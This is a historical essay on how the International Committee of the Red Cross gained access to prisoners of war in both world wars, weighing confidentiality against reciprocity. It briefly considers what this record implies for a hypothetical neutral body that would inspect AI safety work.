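# The International Committee of the Red Cross between enemies at war, and what its record implies for a neutral AI safety body

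## What the ICRC is and how it is meant to work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. Its staff work on both sides of wars. They visit prisoners, trace missing people, carry messages between separated families and bring food and medical care to people caught in the fighting. The ICRC (2016) reported having more than 13,400 staff working in over 80 countries. It has no soldiers and no means of punishing a government that turns it away. Its delegates, the representatives who inspect camps and negotiate with authorities, travel through war zones without armed guards.

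### A Swiss association with tasks under treaties

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in February 1863 (Palmieri and Herrmann, *International Committee of the Red Cross*, 2015). One of them, Henry Dunant, had written *A Memory of Solferino*, a book about the wounded of a battle in northern Italy. In it he proposed that every country have a society of volunteers, prepared in peacetime to help the army's doctors in war, and that states sign a treaty to protect the wounded and the people who came to their aid. The volunteer societies became the National Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. The treaty was the Geneva Convention of 1864, under which wounded soldiers, hospitals and ambulances counted as neutral.

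The Geneva committee meant to promote the new societies and pass news between them, not to do fieldwork. According to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, that changed because the societies of countries at war looked too close to their own governments, and they asked Geneva to send people whom both sides could accept. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–1871, the committee also began to collect news of prisoners for their families. It still had only ten members on the eve of the First World War.

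The closeness to the state that troubled the National Societies is part of their design. A National Society is an auxiliary to its own state, needs that state's recognition to exist, and supports the army's medical services in wartime. The state's enemies therefore have little reason to let it visit their prison camps. Only the ICRC has the job of acting as an intermediary between the two sides, though people use "the Red Cross" to mean the whole movement.

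In Swiss law the ICRC is an ordinary association, which is an odd legal form for a body with that job. The *Swiss Civil Code* opens this form to any group with a political, religious, scientific, cultural, charitable, social or other non-commercial purpose, and the group gains legal personality as soon as its written articles show that it intends to exist as a body. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), between 15 and 25 members govern the association. All of them must be Swiss citizens, the sitting members choose the new ones, and everyone except the president and vice-president serves as a volunteer. No government has a seat, and the members can rewrite the statutes by a two-thirds majority of all members.

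Unlike other associations, the ICRC has formal standing among states. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 name it and give it tasks. The Swiss government, in a headquarters agreement with the ICRC, recognises its international legal personality and guarantees its independence. By April 2015, 103 countries had granted it privileges and immunities like those of diplomats and international organisations. Nearly every government has therefore agreed to let a small group of private citizens, whom no foreign voter or minister chose, carry out these functions. The arrangement is weakest on funding, because governments and National Societies supply most of the money and any of them can stop paying, even though none can outvote the members.

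### The working terms

Suppose that states A and B are at war and each holds some of the other's soldiers. Each is then a *detaining power*, a state that holds prisoners.

*Neutrality* means taking no side in the war, or in any political, racial, religious or ideological controversy. The ICRC will not comment on whether A had the right to invade B, even if the answer looks obvious to everyone else. *Impartiality* means helping people according to need alone. If A's wounded are in a worse state than B's, the surgeon treats A's wounded first, even though A invaded. People often confuse the two principles. Jean Pictet, the ICRC lawyer whose commentary on the principles the casebook quotes, explained that a neutral person declines to judge, while an impartial person judges by rules set beforehand. *Independence* means freedom from pressure by governments or anyone else, so if a large donor wants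 B's prisons left until last, the ICRC refuses.

*Confidentiality* means reporting findings only to the responsible authority. A delegate who finds beaten prisoners in one of B's camps tells the commandant and the ministry above him, not reporters or a court.

The *mandate* is the set of tasks that treaties and statutes give the ICRC. It includes tracing A's missing soldiers but not drawing a new border between A and B. The ICRC also has a *right of initiative*, which lets it offer humanitarian services beyond the mandate's fixed duties. No treaty obliges a state to accept these services. For example, the ICRC may propose that A and B swap healthy prisoners while the fighting goes on, and either government can decline without breaking the law.

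A *protecting power* is a neutral state that looks after one belligerent's interests and nationals in the hands of the other. For example, if A has closed its embassy in B, it may ask neutral C to send diplomats to see its captured soldiers. *Reciprocity* means treating the enemy's people well or badly because the enemy holds one's own. A may raise the bread ration of its prisoners from B in the hope that B will feed A's men, or cut the ration because B has cut theirs. Article 13 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, the third of the four 1949 treaties, forbids the harsher kind of reciprocity by banning reprisals against prisoners, whatever the enemy has done. Governments still think about reciprocity, and much of the ICRC's bargaining power may come from it.

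### How the captives are, and never who is right

Under the ICRC's mandate, its delegates ask how a state treats captives and the wounded, but not which side is right in the war. In its report on the Second World War, which the casebook quotes, the ICRC compared itself to a doctor who treats an injury without going into the guilt that may have caused it. Max Huber, the ICRC's president for most of that war, gave the more practical reason that the organisation is not a court and lacks the means to establish the facts a verdict would need. Pictet wrote that nobody could be both "the champion of justice and of charity", and that the ICRC had long ago chosen charity.

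The statutes give the ICRC many tasks, including relief, tracing, training medical staff and developing the law of war. They also have it work for the "faithful application" of that law and receive complaints of breaches. The mandate therefore allows delegates to judge conduct, for example by telling a commandant in private that his punishment cells are illegal.

This distinction is hard to maintain because different rules apply to wars between states and to civil wars, so the ICRC has to decide which kind it is dealing with. If it treats the fighting in a breakaway region as a war between two states, it has in effect taken a view on whether the region is a state, which may be what the two sides are fighting over. The casebook lists among the ICRC's political difficulties that classifying a conflict can make it seem to take a position on how the conflict began.

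### What the 1949 Conventions require

The First Convention covers the wounded on land, the Second the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, the Third prisoners of war, and the Fourth civilians. Every state has ratified them. A government can withdraw, but if it gives notice during a war, the withdrawal takes effect only after peace is made and the prisoners have gone home.

Under Article 17 of the Third Convention, a captured soldier has to give only his surname, first names, rank, date of birth and service number. Article 122 requires each side to set up an official information bureau at the outbreak of war and, "within the shortest possible period", report every enemy soldier it holds to the bureau. The bureau forwards the details at once by the fastest means available, including the address of the person to be informed. It later forwards news of any transfer, release, escape, hospital stay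 or death. Health reports on the seriously ill should be sent every week if possible.

The information reaches the prisoner's own country through both the protecting power and a central agency. Article 123 provides for this agency in a neutral country and leaves the ICRC to propose how to organise it "if it deems necessary". The agency collects what it can about prisoners, through official or private channels, and sends it on as quickly as possible. The ICRC runs it today as the Central Tracing Agency, whose mail is exempt from postage.

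The Fourth Convention sets up a parallel system for civilians, under which states agreed to give the central agency, a neutral body, facts that they would not give to each other. Article 137, printed in the ICRC's edition of the treaties, *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), requires a national bureau to hold back information that could harm the person concerned or their relatives, for instance if news of an arrest would put a family at risk. But the bureau may not withhold this information from the central agency, which must take care not to pass it on to where it could do harm.

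Article 126 of the Third Convention lets representatives of the protecting powers go wherever prisoners of war are, including places of labour and transit. ICRC delegates "shall enjoy the same prerogatives". They choose which places to visit and talk with prisoners without witnesses. The captor may not limit how long or how often they come. It may forbid a visit only for "imperative military necessity", and then only as an exceptional and temporary measure. Parliament attached the text of Article 126 to Britain's *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*. Article 143 of the Fourth Convention gives delegates the same access to interned civilians.

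The private interview matters most in practice, since a prisoner who speaks in front of his guards will probably report that all is well. But the article also makes each delegate's appointment subject to the detaining power's approval, so that power can reject a delegate even where it may not refuse the visit.

ICRC delegates first gained access by asking for it, and states wrote this right into treaty law afterwards. According to the summary of Article 126 in the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), the article recognised a supervisory role that the ICRC already had before 1949, based on its right of initiative. The *Commentary* also treats ICRC access to everyone detained in connection with a war between states as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

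Other articles are weaker. Under Article 9, the ICRC may do further humanitarian work for prisoners, "subject to the consent of the Parties to the conflict concerned". Article 10 applies when no protecting power is acting. The detaining power must first ask a neutral state or a suitable organisation to step in. If that fails, it must request or accept help from a humanitarian body such as the ICRC.

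Almost none of this applies in civil wars. The four Conventions share an Article 3 for armed conflicts inside one country. It requires both sides to treat captives humanely and forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and executions without a proper trial. It contains no duty to report names, no central agency and no right to visit. Its only sentence on access lets the ICRC, or a similar impartial organisation, offer to help both sides, and either the government or the rebels may refuse. The drafters added the reassurance that applying the article does not change either side's legal status, so a government does not recognise the rebels by letting delegates cross into their territory. Article 3 does not cover riots and unrest that fall short of war, where the ICRC can rely only on the statutes of the Red Cross movement.

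Even in a war between states, nobody enforces Article 126. If one state accuses the other of a violation, the Third Convention provides for an enquiry, but both states have to agree on how it is conducted. A government that closes its camps to the delegates breaks the law, but the delegates still cannot get in.

### The ICRC's own theory

In its 2016 memorandum, the ICRC explains why it thinks governments let its delegates in anyway. It argues that confidentiality builds trust, because an officer has less to fear from a report that goes only to him and his superiors. Trust gives delegates access to prisons and front lines, and allows candid talks in which they can make concrete recommendations. According to the ICRC, those talks change conduct while the violation is still going on, whereas a trial could only deal with it afterwards. The ICRC adds that its staff's safety depends on the same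 trust, and that confidentiality is not an aim in itself.

The ICRC applies its confidentiality rule strictly. Staff must keep silent even after they leave, and the ICRC expects governments to keep its reports secret as well. International courts have accepted that its staff need not testify. When private persuasion fails, delegates may turn to influential third parties who can keep a secret. The ICRC reserves public condemnation for exceptional cases.

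The ICRC wrote the memorandum to persuade courts and governments to protect its papers, and it relies on its own long experience as evidence that private warnings change conduct. That third step is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the secrecy that may make a private warning effective also keeps them from seeing whether anyone heeded it.

Reciprocity could also explain access. Perhaps A admits delegates mainly because B holds A's soldiers and A wants them looked after, while confidentiality only avoids giving A a reason to shut the delegates out later. The way to test this is to look at cases in which a detaining power has nobody of its own in enemy hands, or does not care about those it has. Such a state should still let the ICRC in if confidentiality is the main reason for access, but should refuse if reciprocity is.

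The ICRC's experience is also relevant to AI. Some people who work on AI expect that hostile states will need at least some contact over its dangers, perhaps to pass on a warning about a system that has failed badly, or to have someone check how a rival tests its models. Neither state would let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, but each might let in a neutral AI safety body. This would be a hypothetical organisation that rival states or their AI developers would admit to exchange safety information or inspect AI work. Anyone who wants to build one has reason to ask how the ICRC, which cannot force its way in, has got enemies to admit it, and what it had to give up in return.

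## 1914–1918: the prisoner card index and the published camp reports

The First World War was the ICRC's first big job as a go-between. It did this work without the confidentiality rule that it now treats as the basis of access, and with little legal authority. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which set out the law of land warfare, required states to treat prisoners humanely, but no treaty gave the ICRC any task concerning them. The closest thing it had to a mandate was a 1912 resolution in which an international Red Cross conference in Washington asked it to trace prisoners in future wars and send them parcels.

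On 21 August 1914, less than three weeks after Germany and France went to war, the committee set up the International Prisoners-of-War Agency. The committee's ten members could not open all the mail themselves, so they recruited relatives and friends from Geneva's upper class and soon began hiring clerks. Palmieri and Herrmann count about 1,200 people at work by the end of the year. About 3,000 worked there over the whole war, two-thirds of them women, many hired as typists. In October 1914 the Agency moved into the Rath Museum in Geneva, where, according to the ICRC (2005), 5,000 enquiries arrived every day. To raise money, the staff sold photographs of the camps and foreign stamps from the incoming mail, and put on plays in which they acted.

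### One soldier's card

The ICRC's *The International Prisoners-of-War Agency* (2007) reproduces the card of Private Brahma Camara, a Senegalese soldier in the French army whom the Germans captured. Germany listed the prisoners it had taken and sent the list to Geneva, where it carried the serial number P.90722. A clerk wrote Camara's name, rank, unit and that number on a card, and filed it in the index for the French and Belgian armies. The number let anyone who pulled the card find the list. If a man changed camps and appeared on a second list, his card could carry a second number.

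Families without news of a soldier also wrote to Geneva, often through the local Red Cross. The Agency kept their enquiries in the same index as the prisoners' cards, so a clerk who filed one could find the other. When an enquiry matched a card, the Agency wrote back to the family. The Local quoted an ICRC archivist in 2014 as saying that such a reply could tell a child that their father was alive and where he was. The Agency also passed the information to the prisoner's own government.

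Many enquiries had no match, so the Agency sent copies of them to the National Society of the state that might be holding the man. It also kept an index of the missing by regiment and company, which it used to find captured soldiers who had served with a missing man and might know what had happened to him. This was how J. Le Bourbout, a French prisoner at Afion Kara Hissar in Turkey, came to describe Arthur Doucet's death at sea. Another file recorded where the dead were buried.

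At first the committee would not trace civilians, because the 1912 resolution covered only soldiers. One of its members, the doctor Frédéric Ferrière, thought this was wrong and began answering the civilian letters himself. Soon there were far more than he could handle. By then, according to the ICRC's guide to its wartime archives, he had shown that the work could be done without a legal basis, and the Agency opened a civilian section under him.

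### A list for a list

The system depended on the captors' lists, and the ICRC could not make a government send them. Germany sent the first lists, expected French ones in return, and threatened to retaliate if they did not come. France was slow, and in November 1914 the ICRC complained to the French Red Cross. It then proposed that camp commanders send their lists straight to Geneva. Germany was willing, but France agreed only after the ICRC, afraid of reprisals, pressed the French war ministry.

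Each government was in effect trading news of the prisoners it held for news of its own captured men. Sharing the lists gave away little, since a captured private's name had hardly any military use, and families at home badly wanted the news. A state that stopped sending lists could expect to stop receiving them. The exchange still needed constant attention. In December 1915, Germany stopped sending its lists of prisoners who had died, just as France was coming round to accepting such lists as official death notices. According to the ICRC's article on wartime reprisals, which draws on its archives, the two governments did not agree to exchange them until July 1916. Britain and the Turkish Red Crescent meanwhile accused each other of holding back death certificates.

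Hostile states did not always exchange prisoner lists through Geneva. Italy and Austria-Hungary sent theirs directly between Rome and Vienna. For the front between Russia and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies), the ICRC left the tracing to the Danish Red Cross, which ran its own agency in Copenhagen. These were large exceptions, because most of the war's prisoners were captured in the east. States at war evidently wanted a channel for exchanging names, but it did not have to be the ICRC or even, in the Italian case, a neutral party.

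The published counts of the Agency's cards range from 4.8 to 7 million. They seem to measure different things, although none of the sources explains the gap:

| Source | Cards | What the number probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, history page | 4,805,000 | Cards that the Geneva staff made out during the war |
| ICRC, online archive | 5 million | Cards that users can now search |
| ICRC, archive brochure | 6 million | Everything in the archive, including the Russian file that the Danes drew up |
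| Palmieri and Herrmann | Over 6 million | The Geneva index at the end of the war |

Swissinfo's *How the ICRC stood by First World War prisoners* (2014) gives the highest figure, seven million, without a breakdown. This may be a mix-up with the ICRC's count of seven million soldiers taken prisoner. Six million is the safest total for the surviving index, since it comes from an inventory of the boxes. There are more cards than people because the indexes hold enquiry cards as well as prisoners' cards.

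Palmieri and Herrmann put the number of people at about 2.5 million, and the brochure puts it at two million. Historians estimate that 6.6 to 9 million soldiers were captured in all, so even the larger figure is well under half the total. Copenhagen and the direct exchange between Rome and Vienna probably account for most of the shortfall.

### Camp reports on sale

Families could learn from the card index that a man was alive, but not whether he had enough to eat. In January 1915, ICRC delegates began to visit camps in Germany, Britain and France, and all the main belligerents eventually let them in. Palmieri and Herrmann count 54 missions to 524 camps, as far away as Siberia, Burma and Japan. The ICRC puts the number of delegates at 41, so the visits were a small operation compared with the card index.

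The delegates looked at the same things everywhere. Two of their printed question forms survive in the ICRC's library. The one for French prisoners in Germany covers the buildings, diet, medical care, punishments, work and mail. Afterwards the ICRC sent the report to the detaining power, so that it could correct any problems, and to the prisoners' own government. Then it printed the report and sold it to the public. ICRC librarians have listed the series, which begins with a volume on Britain, France and Germany and later covers Morocco, Russia, Turkey and India, among others.

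The ICRC would not publish its camp reports today. It sold the full text during the war to counter propaganda. A government that received a report on enemy camps could print only the bad paragraphs, and some governments did publish edited versions. With the full text on sale, any journalist or neutral diplomat could see what was missing. Publication also made it awkward for a government to punish prisoners in revenge for alleged cruelty in enemy camps when a neutral visitor had just described those camps as decent.

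This is some evidence against the theory that governments admit delegates because their findings stay confidential. Governments kept admitting delegates after the first volumes came out, when they could expect the findings to be published. They also held hundreds of thousands of one another's soldiers, which fits the rival explanation of reciprocity, that each government admitted delegates so that its enemies would do the same. But most of the reports were reassuring, so publication did the detaining powers little harm. They might have stopped admitting delegates after a series of damning reports.

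The published camp reports may have been too reassuring. In March 1915, the French Red Cross wrote to Gustave Ador, the ICRC's president, that prisoners did not dare to speak freely to delegates for fear of what would happen afterwards. The ICRC concedes in its own guide that historians now treat the rosier descriptions with some reserve. Both sides accused the ICRC of complacency and bias, and it took the complaints from both as proof of its neutrality. That argument is weak because a delegate who is too easily satisfied will also annoy both sides.

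The historian Neville Wylie and the ICRC lawyer Lindsey Cameron write in *The impact of the First World War* (2018) that captors generally kept neutral inspectors, including diplomats acting for protecting powers, out of the zone of military operations. Up to a third or more of all prisoners were there at any time, often in the worst conditions. Elsewhere, local commanders obstructed visits, and France scattered its camps partly to make them harder for neutrals to assess. The printed reports therefore cover a sample of the camps that captors were prepared to show.

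Even so, the visits seem to have done some good. Historians whom the ICRC cites credit them with improving conditions in some camps, and think that favourable reports on British camps made it hard for Germany to justify reprisals against British prisoners. But Wylie and Cameron found that governments also frequently used reports to justify reprisals or to accuse the enemy of bad faith. They still regard neutral inspection as the main new institution to come out of wartime captivity, and one that governments resented but would not give up. In 1918, France and Germany each retaliated by taking away inspectors' right to talk with prisoners out of the guards' hearing, which would have been pointless unless the other side valued those talks.

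### Reprisals against prisoners

In law, a reprisal is a normally illegal act that a state commits in response to an enemy's illegal act, to make the enemy stop. The law of 1914 did not forbid reprisals against prisoners. No neutral court could quickly decide whether the first violation had happened, so each government judged its own case and then punished people who had nothing to do with the alleged violation.

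In 1916, Germany objected to French camps for German prisoners in North Africa. It sent about 30,000 French prisoners to harsh labour camps, many of them in the Baltic region, and let their letters home go through uncensored so that families would put pressure on the French government. France moved the Germans out. Germany tried the same with 2,000 British prisoners, but the British government did not believe it had broken any rule and refused to give way, so the men stayed in the camps longer.

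ICRC delegates had visited the French camps in Morocco and did not think that conditions there broke the law. Members of the committee discussed spreading the delegates' reports to undercut the German justification, and their president reminded French officials that the reports existed. This probably could not have worked. Wylie and Cameron suspect that the German government cared less about the prisoners' health than about the humiliation of Germans being held captive in front of a colonial population, which reports on food and hygiene would not have addressed.

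By 1917, France, Germany and Britain all had prisoners working near the fighting, sometimes within range of their own side's guns. That spring Germany announced that it would send all newly captured French and British soldiers to the front line until France and Britain pulled their German prisoners back. Appeals had failed to achieve this, but the reprisal led both countries to agree to keep German prisoners at least 30 kilometres behind the lines. However, Germany held many more French prisoners than France held Germans, and Wylie and Cameron conclude that reprisals work mainly for the stronger or more ruthless side. Threats and smaller reprisals continued until the end of the war.

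States followed this logic even when it meant breaking a clear treaty rule. The Geneva Convention of 1906 required them to send captured doctors and orderlies home once their patients could do without them. In December 1914, the ICRC sent the belligerents its reading of the rule. Germany disagreed with it, while France agreed fully but kept the German medical staff anyway, arguing that Germany had broken the rule first. In June 1916, Germany offered to release the French, Belgian and British medical staff it held only if Russia released German ones. Returns did not run smoothly until the summer of 1917.

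The ICRC could use only persuasion against all this. In 1915, it and the Swiss government offered to host a Franco-German conference on reprisals, but France declined. On 12 July 1916, it publicly called on all the belligerents to give up reprisals against prisoners. They ignored the appeal, and the French Red Cross complained that it should have been about Germany alone. In 1917, the committee drafted but never published another appeal, in which it accused Germany of serious violations, said that only Britain had openly rejected reprisals, and claimed a duty "to inform the world".

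Fear of retaliation may have protected more prisoners than the ICRC did. According to the ICRC's own article on reprisals, this fear was in some cases probably more effective than either the law or the visits. If so, much of the restraint of those years came from each side's ability to harm the other's prisoners, and the delegates' role was to pass on accurate information so that neither side retaliated over a rumour. The ICRC later argued for a complete ban on reprisals against prisoners, and states wrote one into the prisoner-of-war convention of 1929.

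### Sending the badly wounded home

The exchanges of wounded prisoners went much better. The ICRC proposed them and began to press for them in October 1914, but the Swiss government did most of the persuading to get France and Germany to sign an agreement. From March 1915, trains carried badly wounded Frenchmen from Konstanz, on the German border, across Switzerland to Lyon, and returned with badly wounded Germans.

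The ICRC also suggested that prisoners who were ill or wounded, but not badly enough to go home, could spend the rest of the war in a neutral country. The first group, all tuberculosis patients, reached Switzerland in January 1916, and the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark later took in others. By the end of the war nearly 80,000 men had left the camps in this way.

States agreed to release disabled prisoners, even while starving and threatening others, because each side got its own invalids back. A man who had lost a leg would not return to the trenches, so releasing him did his captor no harm. Wylie and Cameron add that strong public interest pushed officials to act when they would rather have ignored the matter. Over time, governments relaxed the terms by no longer insisting on equal numbers and by choosing men by type of illness. In April 1918, France and Germany agreed to release some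 healthy prisoners whom they had held for more than eighteen months.

Military interests still limited the exchanges of prisoners. Russia suspended its exchanges in March 1916 after an attack on one of its hospital ships. The German High Command held back prisoners who had worked near the front because they might describe German positions once they got home.

### Accusations and the appeal against gas

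The warring countries also accused each other through the ICRC. They complained of shelled hospitals, torpedoed hospital ships and troops who misused the red cross emblem. The ICRC passed these complaints to the other side and printed 32 of them in its *Bulletin* between 1914 and 1919. It did not investigate them. After the war, a Red Cross conference proposed a commission of six neutral countries and the ICRC to investigate the outstanding cases, but the commission never met.

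The committee did take a position on some matters. In April 1917, it sent a note accusing Germany of deliberately breaking the law by torpedoing hospital ships. Its best-known public statement concerned poison gas, which Germany had first used on a large scale in April 1915. The ICRC waited almost three years to denounce the use of gas, and did so then because it believed Germany was preparing a huge gas attack.

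The ICRC's appeal against gas warfare, reprinted as *World War I* (1918), is dated 8 February, when the committee sent it to heads of state, National Societies, religious leaders and the press. It calls gas warfare criminal. Its main argument is that an army under gas attack has to answer with gas or risk destruction, and then try to outdo the enemy, so both sides end up in "the race to invent the deadliest and the cruellest methods". The committee therefore asked for an immediate agreement between the armies, signed under the Red Cross flag.

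The appeal named no guilty party, but the ICRC's leaders were less even-handed in private. In *The Chargé in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, the American diplomat Wilson passed on a confidential message for the US president from Edouard Naville, the ICRC's acting president, and Ferrière, by then a vice-president. They urged the president and his allies to accept the appeal without a day's delay, on condition that the Central Powers did the same. They saw no chance that the Central Powers would agree, and promised the Allies "an immense moral victory". If Wilson's summary of what they told him is accurate, two of the ICRC's leaders were advising one side on how to use a neutral appeal against the other.

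The Allies did not hurry. On 14 February, a member of the House of Commons asked whether Britain would keep using gas for as long as its enemies did. The minister, Lord Robert Cecil, replied that this was "entirely a military question" (Hansard, 1918). In Washington, Secretary of State Lansing told President Wilson that the War Department opposed any such arrangement (*The Secretary of State to President Wilson*).

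When Naville and Ferrière went to Paris in March, the French president told them that the Allies would declare an end to gas if the Central Powers did so too. *The Minister in Switzerland (Stovall) to the Secretary of State* summarised the draft of the Allied reply in April. In the draft, the Allies blamed Germany for starting gas warfare, asked what would stop it from breaking its word again, and said they would consider a ban only if Germany offered detailed and effective guarantees. The British Embassy in Washington wanted the reply to specify a guarantee "of a new and substantial character". Neither text described such a guarantee, and the ICRC could not supply one because it had no way to inspect gas factories or warn an army that the enemy was about to cheat.

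The Allies' official answer reached Geneva in May. They welcomed the idea of an agreement and blamed the other side for the use of gas. Germany answered on 12 September, pointed out that it had supported a ban on poisonous weapons in 1899, and blamed the Allies. Both sides kept using gas until the armistice.

The ICRC describes the appeal as a partial success because its campaign continued after the war and contributed to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas in war. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on the history of chemical weapons, concludes instead that the appeal backfired, since both the Allies and the Germans came to question the ICRC's motives. It also traces the Protocol's wording to a treaty that five naval powers, including the United States and Britain, signed in Washington in 1922. The ICRC therefore probably contributed less to the ban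 than its own account suggests.

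## 1939–1945: prisoners of war and the limits of reciprocity

When war began in 1939, the ICRC had a prisoner treaty that mentioned it by name. Governments had met in Geneva in 1929 and written the lessons of 1914–1918 into the *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*. The convention banned reprisals and required a captor to feed prisoners as well as it fed its own depot troops, keep them out of munitions factories, and have doctors inspect them at least once a month. The captor also had to send home the seriously sick and wounded, however many the other side returned. Each prisoner could send his family a postcard within a week of reaching camp. If a court sentenced a prisoner to death, the captor had to inform the protecting power and then wait at least three months before executing him.

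The convention gave the right of inspection to the protecting powers. Their representatives could go anywhere prisoners of war were interned, enter all their quarters, and talk with them, "as a general rule without witnesses". The ICRC could propose a central information agency, but it had no right to visit. Wylie and Crossland (2016) point out in *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956* that almost everything the ICRC did for prisoners depended on the prior agreement of the governments concerned.

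The drafters of the 1929 convention relied on families to press governments to comply. In *Hidden presences* (2025), Wylie traces this idea to two officials with wartime experience, the British judge Sir Robert Younger and the Swiss diplomat Paul Dinichert. Both had seen governments bargain over prisoners because relatives at home demanded it. Younger thought governments would concede more in such bargaining than they would promise in advance. Dinichert, who presided over the 1929 conference, doubted they would keep humanitarian promises without pressure from families. The convention therefore let enemies meet during a war to make further agreements, so it depended on each government wanting its own men back in good health.

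Under Article 82, the convention remained binding between the belligerents that had joined it, even if others in the same war had not. Germany, Britain, the United States, France and Poland had all ratified it. The Soviet Union had not joined, and Japan had signed but never ratified. Wylie and Crossland estimate that about 70 per cent of the war's prisoners were beyond the reach of any neutral protector. Wylie's later article gives a bleaker figure, with barely 20 per cent of captured servicemen benefiting from the convention's protections. The two figures may measure different things, since a neutral visitor could reach a camp whose commandant ignored much of the treaty.

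### Cards, visits and 90 million parcels

The ICRC reopened its prisoner agency on 14 September 1939. It grew from a small office to some 3,400 professionals and volunteers by the end of 1944, according to Farré's *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* (2012). The ICRC's *El CICR y la Segunda Guerra Mundial* (1998) puts the peak at 3,921, in the spring of 1945. The agency worked much as it had in the previous war. War History Online's *The Incredible Role of the International Red Cross and The Red Crescent* gives totals of 45 million cards and more than 120 million messages, but it is a popular history site, so these figures are best taken as a rough guide.

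By the end of the war the ICRC had 179 delegates in 76 permanent delegations. They checked prisoners' conditions, tried to get them improved, and collected names missing from the captors' lists. Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* reports that delegates visited 12,750 camps in 41 countries. War History Online gives 12,750 as the number of visits, which is more plausible because delegates returned to the same camps. Only about 30 delegates worked in Germany, which held millions of prisoners. The ICRC thought this was far too few, but Germany would not admit more.

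Delegates soon saw that Germany and its allies could not or would not supply all their prisoners properly. Food from outside had to pass through the British blockade, which was meant to keep supplies from reaching Germany. In August 1940, Britain agreed to let relief through if the ICRC could show that none of it helped the German war effort. Each consignment needed its own permit.

The American Red Cross packed parcels in Philadelphia and elsewhere. Ships paid for by London or Washington carried them across the Atlantic under the ICRC's flag, in 127 voyages to Genoa and later Lisbon. The parcels went on to warehouses in Switzerland, and from there to the camps in sealed railway wagons. At each camp, men the prisoners trusted signed receipts, which the ICRC checked against its books. Its delegates also made spot checks during visits. The British could therefore let food into enemy territory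 without having to trust the Germans.

During the war the ICRC moved 430,000 tonnes of supplies, the equivalent of 90 million parcels. American volunteers assembled more than 27 million packages of food, tobacco and medicine, according to an American Red Cross caption on Google Arts & Culture. Farré calls the ICRC a kind of international postman for prisoners, and one link in a chain that the Allies mostly paid for.

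Because the Allies paid for the parcels, the ICRC delivered what each prisoner's own country could send rather than distributing them by need alone. American and British prisoners got four five-kilogram parcels a month, and prisoners of other nationalities got one or two. Even the British supply could run short. The February issue of the British Red Cross journal *The Prisoner of War* (1945) told prisoners' families that 160,000 parcels a week had kept leaving Geneva the previous summer while none came in, because the port of Marseilles had closed. By September the stock was so low that the Red Cross had to hand out fewer parcels.

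### Three theatres

Prisoners' chances of survival depended enormously on who captured them:

| Prisoners | Captor | Captured | Died | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | Germany and Italy | 235,000 | 9,300 | 4% |
| British and American | Japan | 132,000 | 36,000 | 27% |
| Soviet | Germany | 5.7 million | 2.5–3.3 million | 44–58% |
| German | Soviet Union | 2.4–3.2 million | 0.4–1.1 million | 15–35% |

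The Tokyo war crimes tribunal compiled the figures for British and American prisoners. For Soviet prisoners, the historian Christian Streit argued for the higher number of deaths and Alfred Streim for the lower. The low estimate for German prisoners comes from Soviet records, and the high one from a West German government commission that counted many of the missing as dead. The rates are not strictly comparable because most Americans in German camps arrived in the last year of the war, while most of Japan's western prisoners spent more than three years in captivity. Thousands of Japan's prisoners also drowned when Allied submarines sank the unmarked ships carrying them.

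**British and American prisoners in Germany.** Both sides had ratified the convention, and both admitted inspectors. American diplomats looked after British prisoners until the United States entered the war in December 1941. Switzerland then took over, and represented Germany in Britain as well. The historian Vasilis Vourkoutiotis compared the German High Command's orders with what Swiss, American and ICRC inspectors reported from the camps. He concluded that the High Command largely kept to the convention, with some serious exceptions. In 1944, for example, the Germans shot 50 Allied airmen recaptured after a mass escape. Exchanges of the badly wounded also went worse than in the First World War. Hitler thought public opinion could force Churchill to give way, but he pressed too hard and wrecked an exchange planned for October 1941. The men had to wait another two years.

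**Soviet and German prisoners on the eastern front.** The convention did not apply between Germany and the Soviet Union, but at first it seemed they might agree to similar terms. The ICRC telegraphed Moscow on 23 June 1941, the day after the invasion, and the foreign minister, Molotov, expressed interest, according to RFE/RL. Both governments told the ICRC that they would apply the convention's principles. Moscow also offered to observe the older Hague rules on land warfare, but Berlin rejected the offer. The ICRC then received one list from Germany, in August 1941, naming 300 Soviet prisoners, and none from the Soviet Union.

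Germany seems to have let the ICRC visit some Soviet prisoners in the summer of 1941, although the ICRC's 1998 overview says that Germany never authorised such visits. A photograph in the ICRC's archive shows its vice-president, Carl Burckhardt, visiting Soviet prisoners in Berlin that August. In *Instead of arms* (1948), Folke Bernadotte of the Swedish Red Cross also recalled several visits to camps for Russians. After that summer, Germany refused all visits unless delegates could also see German prisoners in the Soviet Union. The ICRC invited Moscow to choose a delegate from a list of six names, four of them prominent Swedes, but according to Bernadotte it never got an answer. The Allies were willing to send food to the Soviet prisoners if someone monitored its distribution, but nobody could, so they sent none.

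**Allied prisoners of Japan.** Japan promised to apply the convention *mutatis mutandis*, or "with the necessary changes", which in practice let it decide what to apply. It sent incomplete lists of prisoners, months late. Delegates could not enter most camps, and where they were admitted, their visits were short and they could not speak freely with the prisoners. Japan also allowed far less relief than the men needed. Prisoners from non-western countries typically got no outside help.

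### What explains the difference

The three theatres come close to a natural experiment, because the ICRC offered its services to every captor and got very different responses. It was at least as discreet with Japan and the Soviet Union as with Germany, but both still kept its delegates out of most or all of their camps, so discretion may have been necessary for access but was not sufficient.

Reciprocity better explains how prisoners were treated. Germany and the western Allies each held prisoners from the other side and wanted their own men back alive. Japan had told its soldiers not to surrender, so the Allies held few of them. Wylie writes that the Japanese government also thought men who surrendered deserved no sympathy, whichever side they had fought on. The Allies therefore had little to offer Japan in return for treating their prisoners well.

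On the eastern front, Germany captured more than three million men in six months and expected to win before the Soviet Union held many Germans. It refused to admit the ICRC until delegates had seen the German prisoners in Soviet hands, while also claiming that there were none because the Red Army killed everyone who surrendered. The demand for reciprocal access was therefore at least partly a pretext.

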